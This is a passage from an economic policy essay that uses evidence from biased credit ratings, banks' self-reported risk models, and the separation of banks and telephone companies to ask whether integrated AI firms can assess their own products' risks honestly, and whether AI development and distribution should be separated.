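A fee gives an assessor a reason to please its client, but an integrated AI firm is more like a company that owns its assessor. In 1984, Security Pacific Bank proposed buying Duff and Phelps, then the fourth-largest rating agency in the United States. The Federal Reserve ruled that Duff and Phelps would have to stop issuing public ratings if the bank bought it, because the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers.

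Moody's later faced a milder version of the same conflict through its shareholders. It became a listed company in October 2000. From 2001 to 2010, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway held an average of 16.4% of its shares and Davis Selected Advisors held 6.9%. Both also owned shares in many companies whose bonds Moody's rated. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, asked whether Moody's favoured those companies.

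In a 2015 draft, Kedia and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds by subtracting one agency's rating from the other's. Both agencies should respond if a company is in trouble or the economy is booming, so a gap between their ratings is more likely to come from the agencies themselves. The draft covers 9,550 new bonds from 972 companies. Of the bonds, 927 came from companies that each made up at least 0.25% of the portfolio of a long-standing large shareholder in Moody's. The estimates below account for company features such as size, debt and profitability.

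| New bonds issued by | Moody's rating compared with S&P's |
|---|---|
| All companies linked to Moody's long-standing large shareholders | 0.47 notches higher |
| Linked companies in which those shareholders had the biggest stakes (top tenth) | 0.73 notches higher |
| Linked companies they had held longest (top tenth) | 0.74 notches higher |
| Berkshire's companies | 0.59 notches higher |
| Davis's companies | 0.45 notches higher |
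| Companies linked only to shorter-term large shareholders | No clear difference |
| Berkshire's and Davis's companies before Moody's listing | No clear difference |

The last row is the most persuasive. The favourable treatment appeared only after Berkshire and Davis became shareholders in Moody's, and it was greater for the shareholder with the larger stake. If the explanation were that Buffett picks unusually sound companies and Moody's is better than S&P at recognising them, Moody's should have rated them more highly before 2000 as well.

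Moody's was also slower to downgrade linked companies' bonds. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's made it about 71 days later, relative to S&P, than it usually did. One extra notch from Moody's was associated with interest costs that were 0.26 percentage points lower, so the average rating advantage saved a linked company about $400,000 a year on a typical $325 million bond. Investors didn't seem to discount the linked companies' higher ratings.

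Kedia and colleagues tested whether shared ownership gave Moody's better information, just as owning a network can give an AI developer better data, and found no sign that it did. The companies that received favourable ratings did not have a lower risk of default, as estimated from their share prices and debts, and the market for insurance against default didn't react more strongly when Moody's changed a linked company's rating. The researchers couldn't run the most direct test, because none of the linked companies' new bonds defaulted within two years.

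*Moody's in new conflict of interest claim* (Alloway, 2014) reports that Moody's told the *Financial Times* that ownership of its shares had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings. Rajgopal described the findings to the newspaper as "some kind of statistical circumstantial evidence" and said that any bias might be subconscious. Nobody has produced an instruction from Berkshire to an analyst, and Moody's stripped Berkshire, its biggest shareholder, of its top rating in April 2009, as *Buffett & Berkshire* (McIntyre, 2009) reported. Ratings could be biased by half a notch on average even if many individual decisions were honest, including some that Berkshire disliked.

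The estimates also depend on the method. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls* compares Berkshire's companies with a weighted mix of similar companies that had no link to it. It estimates a bias that peaked at nearly two notches in 2005 and then faded. The published study by Kedia and colleagues reports weak evidence of the same favouritism at S&P, whose parent company had only one comparable shareholder, and only briefly.

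Studies of environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings have found similar results. These ratings resemble AI risk assessments more closely than credit ratings do, because no later default shows whether the rating was right. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found that the rating firm KLD gave higher scores to companies that shared a large owner with it, while unconnected raters did not favour those companies. The favoured companies with high initial scores also tended to perform worse later. The study covers one rater over a fairly short period. Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, report that commercial ties biased ESG ratings after credit rating agencies bought ESG raters.

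Berkshire owned about a sixth of Moody's and often held only small stakes in the companies Moody's rated. Moody's analysts also knew that S&P would publish its own rating of the same bond. A firm such as Google or SpaceX controls both the AI model and the network, and usually no rival assesses the combination. I therefore expect its assessors to have at least as strong an incentive to be lenient as Moody's analysts had. Their assessments could still be useful, since Moody's ratings of Berkshire's companies were, on average, only slightly too generous.

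### Banks that estimate their own risk

Under international banking rules, many large banks estimate the risk of their own lending. They are a closer match for an AI developer assessing its own model than rating agencies are, because a rating agency has separate managers from the borrower.

Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with capital, roughly its shareholders' money, so that losses don't fall on depositors or taxpayers. The first international standard, from 1988, required the same capital for a loan to any ordinary company, however sound. Banks therefore had a reason to prefer riskier borrowers, who paid more interest. Later standards tried to fix this by making capital depend on the bank's own estimates of risk. Banks know their borrowers better than regulators do, but the change also let a bank hold less capital by reporting less risk. Because capital is expensive,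 it was clear from the start that banks would be tempted to understate risk.

According to a Cato Institute research brief, German supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time. For a while, the same bank therefore had some loans under the old rules and others under its own model. In *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used this overlap to study the models' effects. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, especially banks with more to gain from doing so. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. In a 2015 draft, Behn and colleagues estimated that banks' predicted default rates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For example, a bank that predicted defaults on 1.5% of its loans would have seen 2% to 2.5% of them default.

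Loans made under the new system had lower official risk estimates but higher actual losses. They also carried higher interest rates, according to a 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation*. This suggests that loan officers knew which borrowers were risky and charged them more, while the bank gave its supervisor a lower estimate of the risk. If so, the banks' assessments did not report what the banks knew, even though a supervisor had approved every model before the bank could use it.

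Comparing banks' estimates for the same loan can reveal optimism, as can comparing estimates with actual defaults. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to the same borrower under one agreement, and each may report its own estimate of the chance of default. *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared these estimates in the United States. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low figure, reported lower risk for the same loan. The effect was stronger for large, risky loans and for borrowers that outsiders find hard to judge. These banks' estimates were also less closely related to the loan's interest rate, which suggests that they contained less information. In an earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, the difference in estimated default risk across a whole portfolio reached one percentage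 point.

Banks report a figure for their trading called value at risk, which is the loss they expect to exceed on only one day in a hundred. A day with a bigger loss counts as an exception. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks had many more exceptions in the quarter after their capital fell. A 2014 draft by Begley and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation fall in capital tripled the number. Sudden market turmoil also produces exceptions at honest banks, because their models rely on data from calmer periods. But Begley and colleagues also found a change at the point where the Basel rules suddenly increase the benefit of underreporting, which supports their view that the banks were trying to save capital.

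Underreporting was worst at banks with large trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under stress. Regulators most need accurate figures at such times, which is also when reporting them would hurt banks most. An AI developer might face similar pressure just after a rival releases a better model or just before investors set a price for its shares, although nobody has measured this.

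Regulators responded to these problems by limiting how much a bank could gain from using its own models. In December 2017 the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, agreed on an output floor. A bank using its own models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement depends, with the regulators' standard formulas. The total it uses can't be less than 72.5% of the standard result. Suppose the standard formulas give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. The bank must use €72.5 billion, and it would gain nothing by lowering its own estimate to €50 billion. The EU began phasing in the floor in January 2025, starting at 50%.

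The floor doesn't detect false estimates. A bank whose models give €90 billion can still save capital by lowering that figure to €75 billion. The floor also penalises a bank whose loans really are unusually safe, and may encourage that bank to take more risk. It is attractive because officials don't need to win an argument about every model. But they do need a standard formula, even a crude one, and neither the DSA nor the AI Act has one for the risk of an AI product.

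### When reputation works

Rating agencies have long answered their critics by pointing to their reputations. Investors value a rating only if they believe it, so an agency that inflated a rating to earn one fee would lose many later ones. This argument has some merit, since agencies do downgrade paying customers and the two biggest have survived for about a century.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, built a model to find out when the argument fails. In a simplified form, let *f* be the extra profit from an inflated rating, *q* the chance that a default exposes it, and *R* the future profit that the agency would then lose. The agency inflates the rating if

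*f* > *q* × *R*

Suppose an agency gains *f* = 10 by inflating a rating, and has a *q* = 10% chance of being caught and losing future profits of *R* = 200. The expected loss is 20, so the agency stays honest. In a boom, few borrowers default, so an inflated rating is less likely to be discovered. If *q* drops to 4%, the expected loss is only 8, and the agency inflates the rating. A new competitor can have the same effect by reducing the future profits the agency would lose. Competition also lets issuers collect several opinions and buy the most favorable one.

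Rating agencies profit more from inflating ratings when investors take them at face value and pay full price, whereas sophisticated investors discount suspicious AAA ratings. In a 2009 version of *The Credit Ratings Game*, agencies are therefore more likely to inflate ratings when more investors are trusting, which may be the case in a boom. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment with a similar result. Participants leaned towards their clients' positions, but less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

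Ratings can also sell for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. According to the 2015 draft by Kedia and colleagues, the legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that the big agencies prospered because regulations required investors to use their ratings. An insurer that needs an AAA rating to reduce its capital requirement may not care much whether the rating is deserved. Similarly, a firm that needs to file a DSA assessment before a launch benefits from having the document, whether or not it is accurate.

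Reputation should discipline AI developers more when they sell to businesses than when they serve users of a social network. A business customer with its own security staff can test a model and cancel the contract, which raises both the chance that a wrong risk estimate is discovered (*q*) and the developer's resulting loss (*R*). Most people on a social network will never read the model's risk report, and many would stay even if they learned that it was wrong. However, a scandal can also damage a large firm's other products, so an integrated firm may have a larger *R* than a start-up. The size of that loss matters little if the risk rarely comes to light.

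### Counting the misses

Value at risk is a good test of honesty because a bank makes a forecast every day that can be checked against the market the next. Regulators sort banks by their exceptions into a green zone (0–4), a yellow zone (5–9) and a red zone (10 or more), as CFA Institute (2018) explains, and require more capital from banks with more exceptions. The count normally covers 250 trading days. When JP Morgan's exceptions raised its capital requirement, people familiar with the bank pointed out that the rules set the increase in advance, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty*. The increase did not require proof that the bank had meant to mislead.

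If the true chance of an exception is 1% a day, as the bank says, the bank will leave the green zone in about one year out of nine. If it is 3%, the bank will leave the zone in about seven years out of eight. (Both figures assume that one day's result doesn't affect the next, which is too simple in a crisis.) A single year's results therefore give a supervisor a fairly good idea of whether the bank has understated its risk by a factor of three.

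Some AI harms are frequent enough that forecasts of them can be checked in the same way. A firm that handles ten million image requests a day could forecast how many abusive images will get past its filter, and a random sample would soon show whether the true number was nearer 125 or 500. X gave child abuse material a risk rating of "low" in 2025 but never attached a number to it, so even after the wave of Grok images the following winter, nobody can calculate how far wrong the rating was.

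Counting how often catastrophes happen does little to test a developer's estimate of their risk. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year when it is really 3%. The chance of ten years without one is 90% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher rate, so a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about which rate is right. By then the developer would also have replaced the model many times. And if a frank assessment leads to a repair that prevents a disaster, the record will show a warning and no harm, just as it would if the warning had been mistaken.

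Other harms have happened, or may have, but people disagree about what caused them. These harms are harder to confirm than a default, which has a date and an amount. It can take a jury to decide whether an app damaged a teenager's health, and even a verdict doesn't establish how common the damage is.

An AI developer also has less need than a bank for an accurate risk estimate. A bank loses its own money when a borrower defaults, so it has to estimate the risk accurately for at least one purpose, and the researchers in Germany found evidence of that estimate in the interest rates. If most of the harm from an AI product falls on strangers, its developer may never need an accurate estimate. The lack of a more pessimistic estimate in its files would then be weak evidence that the developer was honest.

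The comparison of banks in a loan syndicate may be easier to copy, because it requires only two assessments of the same thing and doesn't depend on a disaster. Officials will soon be able to compare OpenAI's first DSA assessment of ChatGPT with Microsoft's assessment of Bing, whose AI-generated answers rely largely on OpenAI's models. The products have different users and safeguards, and because Microsoft is an investor in OpenAI, the two companies could agree and both be too optimistic. But if they rate the same risk very differently, officials would still know which underlying tests to ask for.

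## What did separating banks and telephone companies achieve?

An output floor limits what a bank can gain from its conflict of interest but does not remove the conflict. Governments have sometimes gone further and separated the two activities that cause it. Structural separation bars one company from owning both activities. Functional separation allows common ownership but requires the company to run one activity in a unit with its own management, accounts and duties. Both approaches have long records in banking and telecoms.

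### Bad loans sold as good bonds

A company that wants to borrow from the public usually hires an underwriter, which helps set the terms of its bonds and finds buyers for them. Suppose a bank has lent $10 million to a steelmaker and learns that the steelmaker will probably fail. The bank could underwrite $10 million of new bonds, vouch for the steelmaker's financial health, and have it repay the loan with the proceeds. The bank would earn a fee and avoid the loss, which would fall on the bond buyers. Like an integrated AI firm, the bank knows more about the risk than outsiders do and owns a channel for passing it on.

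After the stock market crash of 1929, a US Senate investigation publicised alleged abuses at the securities arms of National City Bank and Chase. Congress then passed the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which barred commercial banks (those that take deposits and make loans) from underwriting corporate securities.

A lender's knowledge could also make it a better underwriter. *Banks in Capital Markets* (Drucker and Puri 2006), a survey of the research, presents this as the main argument against separation. A bank that has watched a borrower for years can vouch for it more cheaply and reliably than a bank that doesn't know the borrower. A bank that sells bad bonds also loses future business.

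Economists tested the two views about sixty years after the Act, using bonds from the 1920s. In *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, Kroszner and Rajan (1994) paired 121 industrial bonds underwritten by commercial banks with bonds from investment houses, which didn't make loans. The bonds in each pair had the same credit rating, were issued within six months of each other, and were similar in size and maturity. By 1940, 32% of the investment houses' bonds had defaulted, compared with 23% of the banks' bonds. By value, the figures were 28% and 11%. The gap was widest among low-rated bonds, where a dishonest bank would have had the most room to mislead investors.

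*The Long-Term Default Performance of Bank Underwritten Security Issues* (Puri, 1994) also found fewer defaults among the banks' issues over seven years. According to Drucker and Puri, this work showed that the two banks at the centre of the Senate hearings had unusually high default rates, so Congress had looked at a poor sample. James Ang and Terry Richardson compared 647 bonds from 1926 to 1930 and found similar default rates for both kinds of underwriter, though they didn't adjust for differences between the borrowers.

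Even if banks' securities rarely defaulted, investors could have been deceived into overpaying for them. Puri therefore examined prices in a 1996 paper, using industrial bonds and preferred stock issued between January 1927 and September 1929. Investors paid higher prices, and so accepted lower yields, when a commercial bank was the underwriter. The difference was largest for securities that outsiders find hard to judge. The banks' securities then did better, which makes it unlikely that the banks had fooled the public.

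Kroszner and Rajan concluded that the public had taken the conflict of interest into account. Buyers who suspect a bank of unloading bad loans offer little for its riskier bonds, so the bank mostly sells safe ones. Unlike the strangers in the picture-button example, bond buyers lose their own money if they misjudge the bank.

The record is less favourable to the banks after 1987, when the Federal Reserve began letting them underwrite again through separate subsidiaries, at first with tight limits on revenue. Focarelli and Pozzolo, in *Conflicts of Interest in Financial Markets*, tracked 5,883 bonds from 1991 to 1999 and counted the defaults between 2000 and 2002. Overall, bonds from banks and investment houses defaulted equally often. But the banks' investment-grade bonds defaulted less often than the investment houses', and their low-rated bonds defaulted more often, so the idea that banks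 had exploited naive buyers could no longer be dismissed.

A later study, *Are universal banks better underwriters?* (Focarelli, Marques-Ibanez and Pozzolo, 2011), was more negative. It examined about 4,000 securities and found that those the banks underwrote were more likely to default overall. The difference was greatest for risky issues and issues that underwriters competed hard to win, and in the first years after the banks entered the market. The banks may have relaxed their standards to win market share or misjudged the risk because they were new to the market, and default rates alone can't show which.

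### A little distance from the lenders

Banks in the 1920s could underwrite securities through an internal department or through an affiliate, a separately incorporated company with its own capital and board. Kroszner and Rajan (1995), in *Organization Structure and Credibility*, found that banks moved strongly towards affiliates during the decade and that regulation didn't seem to explain the change. The bonds that internal departments underwrote appeared to come from better companies, yet they sold for lower prices.

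The 1997 published version of Kroszner and Rajan's paper compared 422 industrial bonds from 1925 to 1929. According to Drucker and Puri, yields were 0.12 to 0.23 percentage points lower on bonds underwritten by banks' separate affiliates than on those underwritten by their internal departments. On a $10 million issue, that would have saved the borrower between $12,000 and $23,000 a year. Kroszner and Rajan argue that investors trusted an underwriter more when it was more separate from the bank's loan officers. They also found evidence that bank managers worried about how underwriting through an internal department looked.

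This is the banking finding closest to the question about AI, because the affiliates gained without a change of ownership. If it carries over, an integrated AI firm could make its risk assessments more believable by moving the assessors into a separate company within the group. Kroszner and Rajan thought that regulators' interest in firewalls, the barriers between a bank's lending and its securities business, might be reasonable, but that the market might push banks to build them anyway.

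However, Puri's 1996 paper offers evidence for the opposite conclusion. Securities from internal departments had significantly lower yields than similar ones from investment houses, while those from affiliates did not. Drucker and Puri attributed the conflict to differences in samples and methods, and wrote that "more research is needed to sort out this question".

Even if Kroszner and Rajan are right, they measured what investors believed about the underwriter rather than how honestly it judged a bond. The subsidiaries of the 1990s give reason for caution, because Focarelli and colleagues found that their issues were more likely to default in that decade, even though strict firewalls covering information, money and staff were required until 1997.

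Banks in the 1920s also had a commercial reason to create affiliates, since trusted underwriters got better prices. An AI developer that sells to businesses might have a similar reason, but a social network would have a much weaker one.

### After Glass-Steagall

The Federal Reserve removed most of the firewalls in 1997, and Congress repealed the core of Glass-Steagall with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of November 1999. By then, there was evidence that separation had raised borrowers' costs. Amar Gande, Manju Puri and Anthony Saunders examined 2,992 debt issues from 1985 to 1996 and found that underwriting fees fell after commercial banks entered the market in 1989. Fees fell most for small and low-rated issues, where the banks won the most business. Glass-Steagall had protected investors from a conflict of interest that may have been mild, and investment houses from competition.

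People still disagree about whether the repeal of Glass-Steagall contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The journalist Robert Kuttner told Congress that repeal had let giant banks revive the "structural conflicts of interests" of the 1920s by making loans, packaging them and selling them on. McDonald (2016), writing for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, disputes the claim that repeal caused the crisis. Glass-Steagall had always allowed investment houses like Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, and it had never stopped commercial banks from making bad mortgages. But repeal did help groups such as Citigroup combine many businesses and grow large enough to need rescue.

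Congress partly restored the separation in 2010 with the Volcker Rule, which stops deposit-taking banks from trading speculatively for their own profit and limits their investments in hedge and private equity funds. Regulators have struggled to define a speculative trade. According to *Regulators rethink Volcker overhaul to solve accounting glitch*, one amendment meant to soften the rule alarmed bankers because its new definition might have covered safe assets that banks hold for emergencies. A later revision put the heaviest compliance duties on banks with more than $20 billion of trading assets, the threshold reported in GlobalCapital's *Volcker rule undergoes slimming regime*.

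Jussi Keppo and Josef Korte found in *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions* (2018) that the most affected banks cut their trading more than others did but didn't become less risky overall. They had moved some of the risk elsewhere. The rule was apparently still in force in April 2026, when the regulator of national banks issued a notice renewing its reporting requirements unchanged, according to PolicyRisk's *Banks to Keep Filing Same Old Trading Reports, Yawn* (2026). Newsroom America reported that on 2 December the same regulator confirmed that national banks may invest in venture capital funds if the investments don't give them control.

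Britain chose a looser form of separation. Since January 2019, its largest retail banks have had to put ordinary banking into a ring-fenced company, which stays in the same group as the investment bank but must be able to survive without it. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), the result of a government review, lists five groups with such companies: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander. An independent panel under Keith Skeoch reported in 2022 that ring-fencing had made the major retail banks more resilient and had given supervisors a clearer view of them. The second benefit matters more for AI, because a business is easier to supervise when its accounts, staff and obligations can be seen separately from the rest of the group.

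Ring-fencing also changed where banks lend. Matthieu Chavaz and David Elliott, in *Separating retail and investment banking* (2020), found that groups that could no longer use cheap retail deposits to fund investment banking shifted towards mortgages. That made mortgages cheaper but put pressure on smaller lenders. HM Treasury estimates that the funding advantage of retail deposits was about 0.7 percentage points between 2010 and 2019. It is concerned that growing companies lose access to this cheaper money when they need a product that only a bank outside the ring-fence may sell.

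The UK government has kept the ring-fencing rules but is loosening them. In February 2025 it raised the threshold at which they apply from £25 billion to £35 billion of core deposits. In July 2026 HM Treasury proposed letting ring-fenced banks use up to 10% of their credit-risk-weighted assets for activities the rules now forbid, which it expects could unlock £80 billion of financing. The final rules are due in 2027. The bank regulator is also consulting on letting ring-fenced banks share more staff and systems with the rest of their groups. London South East reports that Barclays is the only one of the five banks to oppose significant reform. A company that has paid for a separation may prefer keeping it to reorganising again, or the separation may hurt it less than it hurts its rivals.

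### Why a network serves its rivals badly

Telephone regulators were concerned about a different conflict. A company that owns the only wires into people's homes may also sell services over them, competing with companies that must rent the wires. The owner can then win customers by connecting its rivals late, repairing their lines slowly, or telling them about technical changes later than it tells its own staff.

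A little algebra shows when this pays. Let *w* be the network's monthly profit on a line it rents to a rival, and *r* the retail profit from serving a customer itself. Bad service drives some customers away from the rival, and a share *d* of them move to the network's own retail business. The rest leave the network, perhaps for cable. Each departure costs the owner *w* and brings in *w* + *r* with probability *d*, so bad service pays if

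*d*(*w* + *r*) > *w*

If *w* is £2 and *r* is £6, the owner gains as long as more than a quarter of the departing customers come to it. If a regulator then halves the profit on rented lines to £1, the threshold drops to a seventh. Cheaper access therefore gives the owner more reason to treat rivals badly, even though in theory it helps them.

Structural separation removes *r*, and therefore the motive, because the network no longer has a retail business. Functional separation changes managers' incentives. If the head of the network earns a bonus only on the network's profit, they have nothing to gain, because the network loses *w* for each departing customer and at best regains *w*. But the group's shareholders and chief executive still collect *r*, and they appoint the head of the network.

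### AT&T, twice separated

In the 1970s AT&T provided most local and long-distance calls in the United States and made the equipment. When its customers began connecting computers to telephone lines, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) feared that AT&T would use its monopoly to take over data processing. In its 1980 Computer II decision, the FCC distinguished basic service, which carries a message unchanged, from enhanced service, which stores or processes it. AT&T could sell enhanced services and customers' equipment only through a subsidiary with its own officers, staff and books. The subsidiary had to buy basic service on the same published terms as everyone else.

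In 1986, the FCC changed its mind and decided in Computer III that separate subsidiaries cost too much, because they duplicated staff and prevented useful combinations. It replaced them with accounting rules, a duty to offer rivals comparable connections, and advance notice of network changes. A federal appeals court sent the decision back in 1990 and again in 1994, in part because the FCC hadn't shown that the weaker safeguards would prevent discrimination. The companies continued to operate under interim rules for years.

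Voicemail is the standard example of a service that separation delayed. In 1981 the FCC refused to let AT&T offer it from within the network, and local telephone companies sold little of it before 1990. Jerry Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997) estimated that voicemail was worth about $1.27 billion a year to consumers by 1994, and counted the years of delay as a loss. Hausman had worked for the telephone companies, and other restrictions also slowed the service. Robert Cannon, in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (2003), credited the rules with letting thousands of small internet providers reach customers over telephone lines in the 1990s. Much of that benefit may have come from the duty to sell connections on equal terms, which remained in force after the separate subsidiary was no longer required.

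By then AT&T had undergone a much more drastic separation. The Justice Department had sued in 1974, alleging among other things that AT&T's local companies obstructed long-distance rivals such as MCI, whose customers often had to dial about twenty digits to make a call. Under a settlement, AT&T gave up its local networks on 1 January 1984. These became seven regional companies, which had to give every long-distance carrier equal access and couldn't sell most long-distance service.

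AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to less than half by 1996. Long-distance prices also fell, but William Taylor and Lester Taylor found in *Postdivestiture Long-Distance Competition in the United States* (1993) that the drop was no larger than the cut regulators had ordered in the fees AT&T paid local networks. The share of households with a telephone rose from about 91% in 1983 to about 93% in 1990, although critics had expected higher local prices to drive poor households off the network.

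Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), found that telecoms patenting by American inventors rose by nearly a fifth after the break-up, and that companies outside the old AT&T group accounted for the increase. This supports the view that AT&T had been holding other companies back, but it is weaker evidence about what AT&T would have invented had it stayed whole.

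The Telecommunications Act of 1996 lifted the ban on long distance for regional companies that had opened their own networks to rivals. The regional companies soon began buying each other, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T itself and took its name.

### Openreach

BT, Britain's former state monopoly, owned most of the country's local lines when broadband arrived. In 2005 it promised the regulator, Ofcom, that it would run those lines through a functionally separate division, in order to avoid a competition inquiry that could have ended in a break-up. The division, Openreach, opened in January 2006 with its own managers, premises and bonus scheme. It had to supply BT's retail business and rivals such as Sky and TalkTalk with the same products, at the same prices, through the same ordering systems.

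Rivals had connected their own equipment to fewer than 300,000 lines at the end of 2005, and to more than five million three years later. Ofcom had also cut the rent for those lines, so the separation doesn't explain all of the increase. In *Unbundling the Incumbent* (2015), Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven found that the rivals' entry increased the number of people with broadband only in the early years, but continued to improve the quality of service. They studied access to the lines rather than the separation of Openreach, and nobody has cleanly measured the effect of either one alone.

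Sky, TalkTalk and Vodafone complained for years about slow repairs and too little investment in fibre, and wanted BT to sell Openreach. In 2016 Ofcom agreed that BT still had the ability to favour its own retail business when making large decisions about where and when to invest. The 2005 rules governed how Openreach treated orders for lines, but had less control over BT's budget decisions. The same weakness can arise in AI, because a risk assessment unit can be independent in each assessment while its parent company decides how many testers it employs.

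Ofcom also found that Openreach had broken rules on compensating rivals for installing high-speed business lines late in 2013 and 2014. In March 2017 it fined BT £42 million, and Openreach agreed to pay the affected companies an estimated £300 million. In the same month BT accepted legal separation, under which Openreach became a company with its own staff and a mostly independent board. Openreach consults its customers without telling BT what they said, but BT still owns it and sets its overall budget.

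Openreach has built full fibre much faster since legal separation. Its full-fibre network reached about one million homes and businesses in early 2019 and more than 20 million by late 2025. But new fibre companies were also threatening to take its customers, and Ofcom had promised not to force down the price of fibre for a decade, so legal separation is at most one of the causes.

### Seven companies to compare

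The break-up of AT&T let regulators compare companies, which matters more here than its effect on long-distance prices. A regulator facing one national monopoly has to rely on the company's own account of how much a line costs or how long a new exchange takes to install. With seven regional companies doing similar work, the regulator can ask the slow ones why the others are faster.

Andrei Shleifer worked out the theory in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). If a regulator sets a company's price at the company's own cost, the company has no reason to reduce that cost and some reason to exaggerate it. Shleifer proposed basing the price on the costs of similar companies elsewhere. In a simplified form, company *i* gets the average cost of the other *N* − 1 companies:

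*pᵢ* = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × Σ *cⱼ*, summing over every company *j* except *i*

Suppose three companies report monthly costs of $20, $22 and $27 a line. The first may charge $24.50, the average of the other two, and keeps $4.50. The third may charge only $21 and loses $6. Reporting $30 wouldn't help the third company, because its own figure affects only the other companies' prices. Shleifer mainly wanted the rule to make companies efficient, but it also removes the reward for overstating costs.

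The scheme fails if the companies agree to report high costs, since each one's false figure raises the others' prices. It also needs companies in comparable conditions, or a way to adjust for known differences such as mountains and long distances between houses. The regulator must also be willing to let an inefficient company lose money.

American regulators never applied the formula in this pure form, but they did compare the companies. In a 1993 ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington noted that regulators had used the seven companies as benchmarks to judge compliance with equal access and to compare how they installed and maintained equipment. By 1999, mergers had begun to make such comparisons less useful. When SBC and Ameritech, two of the original seven, wanted to merge, the FCC objected that it would have fewer independent companies to compare, then approved the deal with conditions.

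The regulator could compare telephone companies because the local network was divided by region. Separating only local from long-distance service would have left one company of each kind, with no similar company to compare it to. Splitting an integrated AI firm into a developer and a social network would have the same limitation. Having several developers answer the same question about similar models would help a regulator more, but that depends on how many developers there are and whether they have to use the same tests.

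Functional separation can produce records that a regulator can compare. When Openreach supplies BT's own retail business, the transaction has a price, an order date and a completion date, which Ofcom can compare with those for Sky. A fully integrated company might handle the same exchange in a phone call between colleagues. Openreach's record of late installations shows that such data can still be manipulated, but Ofcom could also check that record.

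### What the separations were for

| Separation | Main purpose | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Glass-Steagall Act, 1933 | Protect investors from conflicted banks, and banks from the securities market | Largely repealed in 1999 |
| Volcker Rule, 2010 | Keep insured banks out of speculative trading | In force, after loosening |
| UK ring-fencing, 2019 | Keep everyday banking running if an investment bank fails | In force; further loosening due in 2027 |
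| Computer II, 1980 | Stop AT&T using its monopoly against data-processing rivals | Replaced by lighter rules from 1986 |
| AT&T break-up, 1984 | Open long distance and equipment to competition | Ban on long distance lifted in stages from 1996 |
| Openreach, 2006 and 2017 | Give BT's rivals equal treatment | Legally separate, still owned by BT |

None of the six separations was mainly meant to make a company look harder for the dangers of its own products. Glass-Steagall comes closest to being a rule about honesty, since one of its aims was to remove a bank's reason to misdescribe its borrowers, but Congress was at least as concerned about the safety of the banks. No study compares companies' internal risk assessments before and after a separation. Researchers measured defaults, yields, prices and market shares, so any conclusion about AI risk assessments has to be indirect.

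The people these conflicts threatened were also unusually able to resist. MCI knew how many digits its customers had to dial and could sue over it, as it did in 1974. Sky and TalkTalk logged every late repair. Bond buyers could refuse to buy. An AI firm's assessment may be weakest on harms to people who have no contract with the firm and no record of how it reached its decision. Separation would not by itself give them a contract or a record.

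## Should AI development and distribution be separated?

Most people who now want to separate parts of the AI industry aim to help rivals compete fairly, not to make risk assessments more honest. A rule with that aim could still improve assessments, depending on what it forbids.

### Four proposals

Khan (2019) made the best-known recent case for separation in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, three years before ChatGPT. Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that a dominant online platform shouldn't compete with the businesses that depend on it to reach customers. Amazon, for example, could run its marketplace or sell its own-brand goods there, but not both. Khan considered letting a platform run the second business through a separate affiliate, but doubted this would be enough, because American officials have a poor record of checking that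 the two businesses don't share information they are supposed to keep separate.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The main separation they suggest is between cloud computing and the layers above it. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists other options, including barring model developers from other AI markets.

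*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a law that would leave ownership unchanged but forbid a developer to discriminate unreasonably between similar customers on price, access, speed or reliability. The developer's own apps would count as customers. The paper's main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose programming tool relied on Anthropic's models. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave the start-up five days' notice that it was cutting off access. Anthropic also sold a competing tool, Claude Code. Brookings supports the proposed rule but opposes banning developers from making applications, because developers' skills benefit customers.

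| Proposal | What it would forbid | Would Google have to separate Gemini from Search? | Would OpenAI have to separate its models from ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | A dominant platform competing with businesses that depend on it | Unclear | Probably not |
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Common ownership of cloud computing and the layers above it | No, but Google would have to part with its cloud business | No |
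| AI Now Institute, one option | Model developers entering other AI markets | Probably | Probably |
| Ramzanali and Rajan | Unreasonable discrimination between a model's customers | No | No |

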